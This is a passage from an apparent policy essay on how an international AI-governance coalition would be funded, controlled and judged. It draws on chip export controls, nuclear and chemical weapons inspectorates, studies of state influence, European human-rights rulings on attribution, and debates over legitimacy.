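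The next round of controls could cost much more. In April 2026 members of Congress introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026), which would extend the controls to all of ASML's immersion DUV machines, the more precise kind. As introduced, the bill would give allies 150 days to match American controls, with one possible 90-day extension. If they did not, the United States would apply its own controls to their equipment. It could lift them once an ally complied, but would have to restore them if the ally later relaxed its rules. Officials would have to assess incentives for allies, but the bill provides no money for compensation.

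That version also banned ASML from servicing machines at the restricted Chinese factories. Its chief financial officer estimated that a full servicing ban would cut revenue by 14 to 15 per cent and operating income by 16 to 17 per cent, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). In early December, congressional leaders cleared a softened version of the bill for inclusion in the annual defence package, which had not yet passed. Instead of banning servicing, it would require ASML to get American permission to service restricted machines (Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*).

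The MATCH Act's supporters have a reasonable complaint about burden-sharing. American toolmakers such as Applied Materials and Lam Research are not allowed to service China's advanced chip factories, while ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still can. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* says such work can provide up to a quarter of a company's income. It also notes that years of negotiation preceded the bill, but not the pipeline sanctions of 1982. It adds that the bill's losses would fall on particular companies, whereas Europeans in 1982 saw the pipeline as vital to their energy supply.

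The Dutch government objects to being compelled. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told Bloomberg that limits on sensitive technology must come about "on a voluntary basis" (The Straits Times, *Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs targeting ASML sales*). He also complained that Washington was demanding more from its allies while still allowing some advanced AI chips to go to China. The European Commission backed the Dutch, and its trade commissioner said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", according to *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies' expense* in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The dispute grew in the same weeks that the Netherlands was due to sign Pax Silica's declaration.

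European governments also had trouble finding someone to negotiate with. When they complained to the White House, officials replied that the bill was Congress's idea, and its lead sponsor in the Senate refused to change it (Digi24's *Europa, în fața unui nou conflict comercial cu SUA*). Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten then said he would appeal directly to Congress (The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML*, 2026). An ally in an AI coalition could face the same problem if it reached an understanding with an American president and Congress then wrote a stricter rule.

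If the bill passes, Washington will set the minimum level of restriction. The Dutch could still issue their own licences and impose stricter limits, but they would have to refuse any licence Congress wanted refused. ASML's chokepoint gives the Netherlands less control than it seems to, because ASML itself depends on American components and software.

American control has limits too. Washington can block a Dutch sale, but it cannot order ASML to build a machine or supply a particular customer. Its harshest threat is to cut ASML off from American technology, which would also hurt the factories that make American-designed chips, because those factories depend on ASML's machines. The chokepoint may not last. Chinese suppliers' share of chip-making tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, according to one broker's estimate in Hindustan Times.

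### The International Atomic Energy Agency: who pays for inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. Its regular budget in the mid-2020s was roughly €400 million a year, and more than a third of that went to these checks, known as safeguards. Members pay shares based on the UN's scale of assessments, and the United States pays about a quarter.

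Since the 1970s the International Atomic Energy Agency has given poorer members a discount on the safeguards part of their bill, though later reforms reduced it. The discount answered a reasonable objection: countries with no reactors were being asked to help pay for inspections that mostly concern countries with large nuclear industries. Countries without large data centres would have the same objection to paying for an AI inspectorate.

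Voluntary contributions to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) are less neutral than mandatory dues because donors can earmark them for particular projects. Several governments also lend the agency experts free of charge or develop equipment for its inspectors. When Iran agreed in 2015 to limit its nuclear programme, the IAEA estimated that the additional monitoring would cost €9.2 million a year and relied on voluntary contributions for much of it. This let the work start quickly, but an agency that depends on voluntary contributions will find it easier to investigate the countries that worry its donors than to investigate the donors themselves.

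The IAEA's Board of Governors has 35 members, each with one vote regardless of how much it pays the agency. The outgoing board designates 13 of them, chiefly for their advanced nuclear technology, and the General Conference elects the other 22. A state can therefore gain a seat through its technical capability. Following this precedent in an AI agency would favour frontier developers and chip-making states.

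No member of the International Atomic Energy Agency's Board of Governors has a veto. In February 2006 the board voted 27 to 3, with five abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Russia and China voted in favour, but they could still block sanctions, which would need approval from the Security Council, where both have vetoes. The proposed AI agency would similarly separate finding a violation from punishing it.

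The largest contributors to the International Atomic Energy Agency have had more influence over its size than over its findings. For long periods from the mid-1980s, they held its budget to almost no growth after inflation. The United States applied more direct pressure in 1982, after the agency's General Conference rejected Israel's credentials. It suspended its participation and withheld funds until it had assurances that Israel could still take part.

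Member states with good intelligence services have influenced where International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors look. In February 1993, the IAEA's board saw American satellite images of two suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea and backed the director general's demand to inspect them. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2011, an IAEA report on possible weapons work in Iran drew on information from more than ten member states.

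The agency can reject evidence that its members supply. In March 2003 its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that documents describing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. The United States, which had supplied the documents, invaded Iraq two weeks later. The agency had no power to stop a member from acting on its own judgement.

### UNSCOM: inspectors on loan

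After the Gulf War, the Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. UNSCOM had to start within weeks, so governments lent it most of its experts and kept paying their salaries. The United States supplied U-2 spy planes with American pilots, and Germany provided helicopters. Iraq eventually paid much of the operating cost through a levy of 0.8 per cent on the oil it sold under UN supervision, but this gave it no more say over the inspections.

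UNSCOM achieved a great deal with this arrangement, including destroying more than 38,000 chemical munitions. But Iraq hid documents and equipment, and by the mid-1990s the inspectors were trying to find out how. They began to intercept Iraqi security communications with help from American, British and Israeli intelligence.

Intercepting Iraqi communications for UNSCOM, the United Nations commission inspecting Iraq's weapons programs, made inspection very hard to separate from espionage. Some of the units that protected President Saddam Hussein also helped to conceal weapons materials, so an intercepted conversation could help inspectors find documents or a foreign government locate him. In January 1999 The Washington Post and The Boston Globe reported that the United States had used the operation to gather intelligence for itself. In March the Post reported that American agencies had hidden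 listening equipment in the commission's remote camera system without telling its leaders. American officials maintained that their intelligence work had supported the inspections. Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who led UNSCOM until 1997, later said that the United States and other governments had tried to use the inspectors for their own purposes.

The reports at least partly confirmed what Iraq had been saying for years, and they gave Russia, France and China another reason to demand a replacement for UNSCOM. They were only one cause of its end. Iraq had already stopped cooperating, and the inspectors had left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and never returned as UNSCOM.

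In December 1999 the Security Council approved a successor to UNSCOM, its weapons inspectorate in Iraq, with Russia, France, China and Malaysia abstaining. The UN employed the new inspectors and paid them from Iraqi oil revenue. Their head, Hans Blix, wanted governments to give intelligence to the inspectors but receive none in return. MIRI's draft would do nearly the opposite by giving all inspection data to the US and Chinese governments. A country hosting AI inspectors would have good reason to wonder whether the data would also help someone plan a cyberattack or copy a chip design.

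### Charging the owner

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, a state with a declared stockpile pays to destroy it and for international inspectors to verify the destruction, unless the treaty's executive council decides otherwise. All members share the cost of routine inspections in the chemical industry through their contributions to the regular budget, which are based on the UN scale of assessments.

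The rule that possessors pay to destroy their chemical weapons worked best for states that could afford it. The United States paid for its own large programme, which in July 2023 destroyed the last of the 72,304 tonnes that members had declared. It also helped to pay for a destruction plant in Russia and for eliminating Albania's 16 tonnes. When Syria joined in 2013 and said it could not pay, other countries provided money, ships and destruction facilities. A possessor's neighbours find it hard to insist that it pay when they want the weapons gone more than it does. Late reimbursements from possessors also left the treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), short of cash in its early years.

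A similar charge would suit large data centres. If inspecting one full-time cost $4 million a year, the annual fee for the leading cluster that Abecassis and colleagues project for 2028 would be about 0.02 per cent of its $20.6 billion purchase price. A university with sixteen H100 chips, worth about $500,000, could not afford that fee, and even a $50,000 visit would cost a tenth as much as its hardware. A fee proportional to computing power, with an exemption for small research clusters, would avoid burdening such universities, and countries with no data centres would not have to pay for inspections elsewhere.

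Payment of the fee must not depend on the owner's goodwill. If the world's three largest AI companies provided most of an inspectorate's income and could delay payment after an unwelcome finding, they could pressure it. Governments could collect the fee in advance as a condition of buying chips or connecting to the grid. The inspectorate could also keep a reserve to fund its work during a dispute.

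The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) shows how reliance on a large contributor can threaten an inspectorate's independence. In 2002 the United States, which was responsible for 22 per cent of the regular budget, campaigned to remove the director-general, José Bustani, and made clear that its funding was at stake. It accused him of mismanagement, but he believed the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which could have complicated the case for war. The members voted to remove him by 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international labour tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him compensation, but he did not get the job back. The vote was formally a collective decision, and some governments may have agreed with the American complaints, but most inspectors would have understood that it was risky to offend the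 largest contributor.

### The Proliferation Security Initiative

In December 2002 Spanish marines boarded a ship carrying North Korean missiles to Yemen, then had to let it go because nobody had legal grounds to seize the cargo. The following May the United States launched the Proliferation Security Initiative to make it easier to stop shipments connected with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. More than 100 governments have endorsed its principles. The initiative has no treaty, secretariat, common budget or voting body. A group of about twenty states does most of the planning, and each government decides for itself whether to stop a ship.

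The number of countries endorsing the Proliferation Security Initiative is a poor measure of how often they act. In 2005 Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice claimed eleven successful efforts in nine months by the United States and ten partners, but gave no details of most of them. The best-known interception is that of the BBC China, a German-owned ship that was carrying centrifuge parts to Libya in 2003 and went to an Italian port for inspection. Officials have disagreed about whether the initiative deserves credit for it or the countries would have acted anyway. The total number of successes is impossible to judge because governments may hide them to keep smugglers from learning how they happened.

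Some small members matter because the coalition needs their legal consent. A warship generally needs permission from the state where a merchant ship is registered before boarding it on the high seas, and Liberia and Panama register a large part of the world's fleet. Both signed boarding agreements with the United States in 2004. Liberia's allows American forces to assume permission if it does not answer a request within two hours. Liberia pays almost nothing and sends no ships, but intercepting a ship registered there without Liberia's consent could be unlawful.

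An AI coalition could use agreements like these to search cargoes for smuggled chips. But Liberia, by accepting the two-hour rule, gave up much of the bargaining power it would have had if Washington had needed its active consent each time. China never endorsed the initiative, and boarding agreements would not cover chips that cross its land borders or travel by air.

### Cash, staff, information and chokepoints

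| Case | Who bore the main costs | What gave a member control | What limited that control |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom | Exporting firms | American aid at first, then a veto over exceptions | National overrides, evasion and open refusal in 1982 |
| Chip controls | Toolmakers and chip firms | American technology inside foreign machines | Dependence on ASML; Chinese substitutes |
| IAEA | Members, with a discount for poorer ones | Intelligence about where to look; large budget shares | One vote each on the board; experts who test evidence |
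| UNSCOM | Lending governments and Iraq | Lent staff, aircraft and listening equipment | Iraqi obstruction; loss of trust |
| Chemical weapons treaty | Possessors, and all members for industry inspections | The largest budget share, in the Bustani case | Majority vote of the members |
| Proliferation Security Initiative | Each state that acts | Ships, intelligence and rights to consent | No state has to take part |

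Chokepoints gave the United States the most direct control in these cases, because it could stop another country's sale without winning a vote. They are much more useful for denying technology than for getting reluctant partners to carry out inspections. Using a chokepoint also costs the controlling state little when a foreign company loses the sales, which makes it tempting to overuse.

Governments could control where inspectors looked by supplying information, even if they paid little and held no special seat. The IAEA was better placed than UNSCOM to resist this because it had its own permanent staff and could compare several sources. That supports giving an AI inspectorate its own analysts and information from more than one source, preferably from rival governments.

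Money gave control only when the payer could withhold it. Iraq's oil revenue paid for inspections that Iraq opposed, and states with chemical weapons had to pay costs set by a treaty. The United States had influence at the IAEA in 1982 and at the OPCW in 2002 because both agencies feared losing its contribution. Governments can also recall staff they lend, but those staff see what the inspectors see, so a government may learn more by lending one expert than by paying for ten. An AI coalition short of specialists would be tempted to borrow them from the United States and China, or from the companies it inspects. Hiring its own would take longer and cost more, because it would be competing with those companies for the same people.

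## Judging control after the event: studies of influence and court rulings

The United States objected to 30 of the 31 exceptions that CoCom rejected in 1977, but this does not show how many the other members would have rejected without the United States. Political scientists have tried for decades to measure how much one member changes a group's decisions. Judges face a related problem when a multinational force harms someone and each government involved argues that another was in charge.

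### What would have happened otherwise

The political scientist Robert Dahl wrote in *The Concept of Power* that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. A man on a street corner who orders drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, even if they all keep to the right, because they would have done so anyway. A policeman who makes them turn off the road does have power over them.

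Dahl measured power as a change in probability. Suppose the Senate has a 0.4 chance of raising taxes if the president appeals for the increase on television and a 0.1 chance if he does not. The president's power over that vote through a televised appeal is 0.3. Power can also be negative, as it would be for the United States if its request for an inspection made other governments less likely to approve it.

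Two further conditions are useful to an investigator. The attempt to influence must come before the response, and the parties must have some connection. Dahl imagines a company president whose officials always carry out his policies, although the head of sales suggested each policy first. He adds that a record of when each Soviet leader took a position would reveal a great deal about who ran the country.

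Dahl saw no satisfactory way to combine power over different people and decisions into one figure. He could get ten students to attend an exam on a Friday afternoon, and the local police could keep about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying. Nobody could say whether he or the police had more power without choosing arbitrary weights. Similarly, a coalition member might have great power over inspections and very little over sanctions, and an overall score would hide this.

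Researchers see only one version of each decision. They can't rerun the Senate vote without the television appeal, so they look for many similar decisions, or for an event that changes one government's position while most other things stay the same.

In 1962 Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that research on decisions overlooks issues that never come up for a decision. A powerful group may be able to limit debate to questions that do not threaten it. Under MIRI's draft, for example, Japan might never request an inspection in Nevada because it expects an American veto. Anyone counting votes would find no dispute, even though the United States had avoided an inspection.

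Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, replied that the idea of a "nondecision" had not become a useful analytic tool. Debnam argued that it failed to separate covert control from a more general bias in how a community works, and that the ordinary study of decisions could already do what the idea required. The reply has some force, since Japan might also have stayed silent because its evidence was poor. Dahl's definition can cover the case too, because one government can cause another to decide not to ask. But to show that this happened, a researcher would need something like a Japanese memo explaining why the government decided not to ask, and such memos are much rarer than voting records.

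### Measuring who gets their way

The usual method for comparing many decisions is preference attainment. Researchers ask experts what each government wanted on an issue, place those positions and the outcome on a scale from 0 to 100, and measure how far each position is from the outcome. A shorter distance means greater success.

In *How the European Union does not work*, Golub multiplies the distance between an outcome and each government's position by the importance that government attached to the issue. One example is an EU decision on honey labelling, scored from 0 for no label of origin to 100 for a label naming the region. The outcome was 80, which was 60 points from Germany's position and 20 from Portugal's. Germany considered the matter fairly trivial, while Portugal cared about it a great deal. With invented weights of 0.2 for Germany and 0.9 for Portugal, the losses are 12 and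 18, so Germany did better even though the outcome was closer to Portugal's position.

This adjustment works better as a measure of disappointment than as a measure of influence. A government that cared about nothing would have a loss of zero on every issue, even if it had no influence over the European Union's decisions.

Robert Thomson and colleagues assembled the main dataset, which covers 162 disputed issues in 66 legislative proposals from 1999 to 2001. In *States' bargaining success in the European Union*, Arregui and Thomson used an updated version that extends past the EU's 2004 enlargement and found no clear winners or losers among the member states.

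Golub disagrees, using the original 162 issues. Earlier researchers had compared each state's average success and found that the margins of error overlapped. Golub compared pairs of states issue by issue, which can reveal a small but consistent gap that the averages hide. The small state did significantly better in seven of the 44 comparisons between a large state and a small one, or in fourteen with estimates for missing positions. No large state did significantly better than any small one. France, Germany and Italy fared worst.

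The two studies disagree, but neither found that large states regularly get more of what they want from everyday EU laws. This is a reason not to infer control from size, but it doesn't show that Luxembourg had more control than Germany. The small states' advantage appeared under weighted majority voting but not when the rules required unanimity, and Golub warns that three years may be unrepresentative. All the issues also came from proposals the European Commission had made, so the data leave out anything a government kept off the agenda.

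An AI coalition might be harder to study this way. The EU passes enough laws for meaningful averages, whereas a coalition might disable two data centres in a decade. Researchers could apply the method to frequent decisions, such as which sites to inspect, but would learn little from them about who controls the use of force.

### Luck and power

A government can also get what it wants without affecting the outcome. The philosopher Brian Barry divided success into luck, which is how often someone would get their way without trying, and decisiveness, which is the difference their effort makes. A member that gets its way in 80 per cent of votes, and would have done so in 75 per cent without trying, has a decisiveness of 5 percentage points. Decisiveness is essentially Dahl's measure. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund 2005) discusses the related question of when to call people who benefit from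 a social arrangement powerful and when to call them merely lucky.

Suppose an AI coalition decides to inspect 60 percent of its members' large data centres each year. Norway wanted 60 percent and the United States wanted 90. On preference attainment, which measures how close the outcome is to what each member wanted, Norway scores perfectly and the United States is 30 points away. But the United States raised the figure by 40 points, from 20 percent to 60, while Norway had no effect on it.

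Researchers cannot observe the figure of 20, but they can try to estimate it by tracing how the decision developed. They would check whether 60 appeared in a draft before Norway mentioned it, which governments had proposed lower figures, and what those governments received before they gave way. Haege's *Bargaining power in informal decision-making* did something similar for the EU, checking which of the governments' stated positions ended up in the legal text. Larger countries stated more positions, and a position's chance of success depended heavily on how many governments supported it.

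Tracing works less well when people anticipate an objection. If the coalition's staff never draft rules they expect the United States to dislike, the files will contain no American demand. Norway and the United States would then both appear lucky, although the staff were adapting only to the United States.

### Informal control at the IMF

The United States can veto only a few major decisions at the IMF and has far too few votes to approve a loan alone. Randall Stone (2008), in *The Scope of IMF Conditionality*, explains how it can still take control of lending when it cares enough.

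The IMF lends in return for promises about economic policy, known as conditions. The managing director proposes a loan and the Executive Board, which represents the members, approves it. The board almost always agrees unanimously, and it cannot amend a loan that staff have already negotiated. These rules formally give the managing director a great deal of power, but Stone argues that the United States can shape the proposal before the board sees it. The IMF's headquarters are in Washington, and the American director routinely interviewed the heads of missions to Latin America before and after they travelled. Most other directors knew much less, because directors generally had no access to the confidential documents that guided negotiations.

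Stone tested this account on the IMF's loan conditions for 96 borrowers between 1992 and 2002, sorted into nineteen categories. The typical programme had about six categories under review at a time. American influence narrowed the range of conditions, but only for countries that mattered to Washington and badly needed the money. For ordinary borrowers in ordinary times, the IMF's staff had broad discretion. Other leading members tolerate the exceptions, provided that the United States does not make too many, because the exceptions keep it committed to the institution.

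If an AI inspectorate worked this way, its leading member would leave most inspections alone and step in occasionally to protect an important ally. An outsider could review a hundred routine inspections, all free of interference, and wrongly conclude that the inspectorate was independent. Non-routine inspections would be more informative, especially those of the leading member's allies that had broken the rules.

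*The Informal Governance of the Fund* (Stone 2008) uses interviews and classified IMF files to examine six financial crises, from Mexico's in 1995 to Argentina's in 2001. G7 deputy finance ministers usually agreed on the size of the loan informally, often in a conference call, and the IMF board approved it afterwards. The United States played a central role in all six crises. It was especially involved in setting structural reform conditions for Indonesia and South Korea, which is in some tension with the statistical finding that American influence narrows loan conditions.

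In most of these crises, American preferences were close to those of the other G7 governments and of the IMF itself, so the United States may have got the loans it wanted partly because the others wanted them too. The evidence is more persuasive where governments pressed the IMF to excuse a borrower that had broken its promises. The rules would have suspended the loan automatically, which gives a fairly clear alternative for judging the governments' influence. Stone found that such leniency was widespread in Russia and Argentina, and thinks it contributed to their crises.

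### Aid for votes on the Security Council

Studies of the UN Security Council come closer to an experiment. Ten of its fifteen members serve two-year terms and cannot serve again immediately, so researchers can compare the same country before, during and after its term.

Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, found that a developing country's American aid rose by 59 per cent while it was on the council, and its UN aid by 8 per cent. Aid rose sharply in the year of the country's election and fell back almost as soon as it left, which counts against the explanations that the United States had become more aware of the country's needs or that the country was gaining international influence anyway. The increase was also larger in years with major diplomatic events, when a vote was worth more.

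These countries had very little voting power. Kuziemko and Werker cite a calculation that gives each of the ten elected members less than 0.2 per cent of the power on the Shapley-Shubik index, against 19.6 per cent for each permanent member. Voting power this small cannot explain why anyone would pay for an elected member's support. One reason to pay is that the United States values large majorities, and unanimous ones most of all, for the sake of public opinion.

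Dreher, Lang and colleagues (2021), in *Bilateral or Multilateral?*, examined members' votes on 2,530 proposed resolutions between 1946 and 2015. Countries that always voted with the United States in a given year received about 42 per cent more American aid and 51 per cent more in IMF loans. Those that voted differently even once received no significant increase in either. World Bank loans followed a similar pattern, though the difference between the two groups could have been due to chance.

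Friendly countries received more American aid, while countries with cooler relations received larger loans from the IMF and the World Bank. Dreher and colleagues suggest that an American president would face criticism at home for openly paying an unfriendly government, and can avoid it by using an institution whose decisions are hard to trace. As a check, they examined the Islamic Development Bank, to which the United States does not belong, and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, where it has less influence. Countries that voted with the United States received no extra loans from either bank.

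An earlier study, *Global horse trading*, found that elected members of the council were more likely to be in IMF programmes and that their loans came with fewer conditions.

This evidence makes it likely that countries traded votes for money, but it does not show how many votes the money changed. Some loyal countries would have voted with Washington anyway, and the aid may have been a reward for their loyalty. Dreher and colleagues reduce this problem by accounting for how each country voted in the UN General Assembly, but they cannot observe how it would have voted on the council without the aid. In an AI coalition, the payment might be a shipment of advanced chips or cheap access to a frontier model. An investigator would have to compare the dates of those deals with the dates of important votes.

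### Whose act was it?

Courts ask a narrower question than political scientists do. They decide attribution, meaning which state or organisation an act legally belongs to. A government can greatly influence an operation without the operation legally counting as its act. Whether an act was unlawful is a separate question, which depends on whether it broke an obligation.

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted rules on this subject in 2011. They are not a treaty, and their authority depends partly on whether governments and courts accept them. Article 7, in the Centre for International Law's *2011 Draft Articles on the Responsibility of International Organizations* (2011), covers soldiers or officials whom a state lends to an organisation but does not fully hand over. Their conduct counts as the organisation's if the organisation has "effective control" over that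 particular conduct. A judge therefore has to establish who directed the specific arrest or shooting, not just who held overall command.

The European Court of Human Rights took a different approach in *Behrami and Behrami v. France and Saramati v. France, Germany and Norway* (2007), four years before the Commission finished its rules. In March 2000, boys in Kosovo found unexploded cluster bombs from NATO's air campaign. One went off, killing a boy and blinding his brother. Their father argued that French troops, who led the international force in the area, should have marked or cleared the site. In the other case, the force had detained Ruzhdi Saramati for about six months, first under a Norwegian commander and then under a French one.

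The court decided that the Security Council, which had authorised the force, kept "ultimate authority and control" over it even though NATO ran the operations, so it attributed Saramati's detention to the UN. It also held the UN responsible for the failure to clear the bombs, because mine clearance was the job of the UN's civilian mission. The UN is not a party to the European Convention on Human Rights, so the court could not hear either complaint.

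Many lawyers criticised this reasoning because the Security Council had set the mandate and received reports but did not choose whom to detain. A permanent member could also have vetoed any attempt to end the mandate, but the court considered this objection insufficient. Defenders can say that governments might refuse to lend troops to the UN if they had to answer for everything those troops did. English judges were still treating the decision as highly persuasive almost ten years later, in a case about British troops in Kosovo.

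In *Al-Jedda* (2011) the same court reached the opposite result about Iraq. British forces had held Hilal Al-Jedda, a dual Iraqi and British national, in Basra for more than three years without charge. Britain argued that the detention was legally the UN's act because a Security Council resolution had authorised the multinational force. The court found that the council had neither effective control nor ultimate authority and control. British officers had decided to detain him, in a prison run only by British forces, and UN officials had objected to the force's use of detention without trial. The court held Britain responsible and found that it had violated his right to liberty.

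The Dutch Supreme Court went further in *Nuhanović* (2013). After Bosnian Serb forces captured Srebrenica in July 1995, thousands of people sought safety at the base of a Dutch battalion serving with the UN. Hasan Nuhanović worked there as an interpreter. The Dutch soldiers made his brother leave, his father went with him, and Bosnian Serb forces killed them both.

The Netherlands argued that the UN had been in command. The Supreme Court relied on Article 7 and looked at all the circumstances of the soldiers' conduct. When the soldiers acted, the UN mission in the town had failed, and the government in The Hague was closely involved in decisions about the evacuation. The court held that a state could have effective control without overriding the UN's orders, and that the same act could be attributed to both the state and the UN. It therefore upheld Dutch liability without having to decide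 whether the UN was also responsible.

*Jaloud* (2014) concerned Dutch troops serving in a division under British command in southern Iraq. In April 2004 a Dutch lieutenant fired 28 shots at a car that had driven through a checkpoint, and a passenger, Azhar Jaloud, died. The Netherlands argued that Britain and the United States, as occupying powers, had authority in the area. The European Court of Human Rights noted that the Netherlands had kept full command of its soldiers and had issued its own rules on using force. Dutch soldiers were also supervising the checkpoint. The court held that Jaloud had come under Dutch jurisdiction and that the Netherlands had failed to investigate his death properly.

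Since 2007, the European Court has paid more attention to who ran a particular prison or checkpoint than to who authorised the mission. The judgments offer limited guidance on AI enforcement. They concern detention, shootings and people seeking shelter, all with soldiers close by. A cyberattack from another continent might not bring anyone within the court's jurisdiction. The court also cannot hear complaints against the United States or China, which are not parties to the Convention.

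### One operation, judged several ways

Suppose an AI coalition has 34 members and the legal status of an international organisation. Its council consists of states A and B, which must agree. A reports that a country outside the coalition is close to finishing a prohibited training run, and proposes destroying the data centre with missiles. B refuses, but says it would approve a temporary shutdown. A accepts. A's specialists disable the cooling system from a base lent by C, D agrees to pay most of the cost, and the other thirty members endorse the operation the next day.

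Dahl's measure requires an estimate of how likely the shutdown would have been without each member's part. If the chance was 90 per cent with everyone's help, it would have been zero without A, because nobody else had the intelligence or the software. It would have been 20 per cent if B had refused altogether, because A might have acted alone. It would have been 60 per cent without C's base, because A could have used a ship instead, and 85 per cent without D's share of the money, because A could almost certainly have paid it. The thirty endorsements came too late to affect the decision, unless A had been counting on them. The differences are 90 points for A, 70 for B, 30 for C, 5 for D and 0 for the endorsements. They add up to more than 100 because the operation depended on several members at once.

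Preference attainment can be measured on a scale where 0 is no action, 50 is a temporary shutdown and 100 is destruction. The outcome was 50. A had wanted 100, B and D 50, C 40 and the thirty others 20 on average. A, which had the most power on Dahl's measure, was furthest from getting what it wanted. B and D both got exactly what they wanted, but D was just lucky, because only B's refusal changed the plan.

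A's specialists took orders from A and chose the moment and method of the shutdown themselves, so under Article 7 the shutdown is legally A's act. The reasoning in *Al-Jedda* and *Jaloud* supports the same conclusion. A court that followed *Behrami* might attribute the shutdown to the coalition, because the council had authorised it and could in theory withdraw permission. That would be strange, since A could veto the withdrawal. Under *Nuhanović*, the shutdown could be the act of both A and the coalition if the council had also controlled the details.

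B's approval would probably not make the shutdown B's own act, even though B could have blocked the authorisation. The coalition might be responsible for authorising something it had no right to do itself, but this is separate from attribution. C could be responsible for assisting A if C knew what A planned and the operation would have been unlawful for C to carry out. The same goes for D, though it is harder to show that money contributed to a particular attack. Publicly endorsing an act normally isn't enough to make it one's own.

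| Method | A | B | C | D | The other thirty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of voting power | Half | Half | None | None | None |
| Dahl's measure (invented figures) | 90 points | 70 points | 30 points | 5 points | 0 |
| Distance from the outcome | 50 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 30 on average |
| Effective control | A's act | Not B's act | Not C's act | Not D's act | Not their act |
| Ultimate authority (*Behrami*) | The coalition's act | The coalition's act | The coalition's act | The coalition's act | The coalition's act |
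| Responsibility for assisting | Not needed; A acted itself | Unclear | Possible | Possible, but harder to prove | Unlikely |

The methods' results differ most for B. It had half the votes and changed the operation from a missile strike to a shutdown, yet it probably wouldn't be held legally responsible for the act itself. C had no vote and much less influence, but might be easier to hold responsible because it gave physical help. An injured person would want to know whom to sue, while a government thinking of joining would care more about who could have stopped the attack.

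B's influence also depended on A's honesty. If A had exaggerated how close the training run was to finishing, B might have approved an operation it would otherwise have blocked. The table would look the same, but B would have had much less control over the decision than its veto suggests.

### The records an outsider would need

Most of these judgements depend on documents that a coalition might never create. A public list of votes would show that A and B approved the shutdown but would not mention the missile plan, so a history based on that list would leave out B's influence.

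The coalition would therefore have to keep every proposal, with its date and sponsor, including those that members withdrew. It would also need to record refusals, even informal ones, with their reasons and conditions. A note that B rejected missiles on Monday and A proposed a shutdown on Tuesday would be better evidence of control than the final vote.

The file should show who supplied each intelligence claim, when other members saw it and whether anyone checked it independently. It should also show who gave each order in the operation, who could have cancelled it and until when. C's agreement to lend the base should state what A told C about the target. Records of payments, chip licences and other favours around the same time would help an investigator judge whether D or any of the thirty received something for their support.

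*Jaloud* shows how easily such evidence is lost. Investigators did not question the lieutenant until hours after the shooting, and nobody kept him apart from other witnesses in the meantime. Metal fragments from the body went missing. The Dutch judges who reviewed the case never received a list of the Iraqi personnel who had also fired. Logs from a cyberattack would be easier to copy than metal fragments but also easier to delete, and the attacker would hold most of them.

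Secrecy is the main obstacle to judging control after the event. Stone argues that the IMF can't defend itself by pointing to a clear record because it combines informal talks with confidentiality. Stone recommends moving memos and correspondence to the archives and opening documents that are no longer operational. Stone's full study of the six crises remains unpublished because it draws on highly classified files. An AI coalition would have better reasons than the IMF to hide some details, such as a software flaw it might use again. It could remove those details and still release the dates, sponsors and refusals after a fixed number of years.

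Governments that expect publication may also settle matters by telephone before anyone writes a proposal. A rule requiring officials to log such calls would help, though it would be hard to enforce against the strongest members. It would give some further protection if at least two rival members kept complete copies of the records, because one member could not then quietly remove the page that recorded another's refusal.

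## Legitimacy: the arguments and the survey experiments

Good records could show who controlled a coalition, but not whether it had the right to give orders. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two senses of legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, which includes making rules and penalizing violations. It is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe it has that right. An AI coalition could have either kind of legitimacy without the other. Voters might trust a coalition because they wrongly believed that each of its thirty signatories had made its own decision, or distrust one that had treated all its members fairly.

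### The complaint against rule by a few

If Canada joined under MIRI's draft, it would consent to American and Chinese inspectors ruling on a Toronto university's training run, but not to any stricter rule the council added later.

Canadians could also object to who makes the rules. American and Chinese developers have done most to create the danger, and the race between the two countries is a large part of the reason for a treaty. MIRI's draft makes both governments pay for the inspectorate, which seems fair, but those who pay to reduce a risk they created do not normally gain the right to govern the other people exposed to it. Defenders can answer that no limit would work without these two governments. That is a good reason to require their consent to limits on their own projects, but a weaker reason to give them control over a Canadian university.

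Small members may also object to how the leaders use their names. A government that signs a treaty and admits inspectors has made a real decision, even if it never votes again. But the leaders use its membership as cover if they present it as proof of a joint decision that never took place, as critics said the White House did with its list of supporters for the Iraq war. Useful evidence would include whether the government agreed before or after the operation, what it knew at the time, and what it would have lost by refusing. Payment alone does not show that a member was used as cover, since Colombia wanted to fight in Korea but lacked the money.

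Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a coalition of democracies in June 2026. Its members would coordinate regulation, share chips with trusted partners and restrict adversaries' access to them. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, replies that such a group would struggle with verification, because inspectors need to see the places where the risks are, including rival countries. It would also struggle with legitimacy, because those expected to comply should have had some part in shaping the rules. Ryan notes that developing countries appear in Amodei's essay only as possible recipients of benefits, although weak health systems and cyber defences leave many of them especially exposed.

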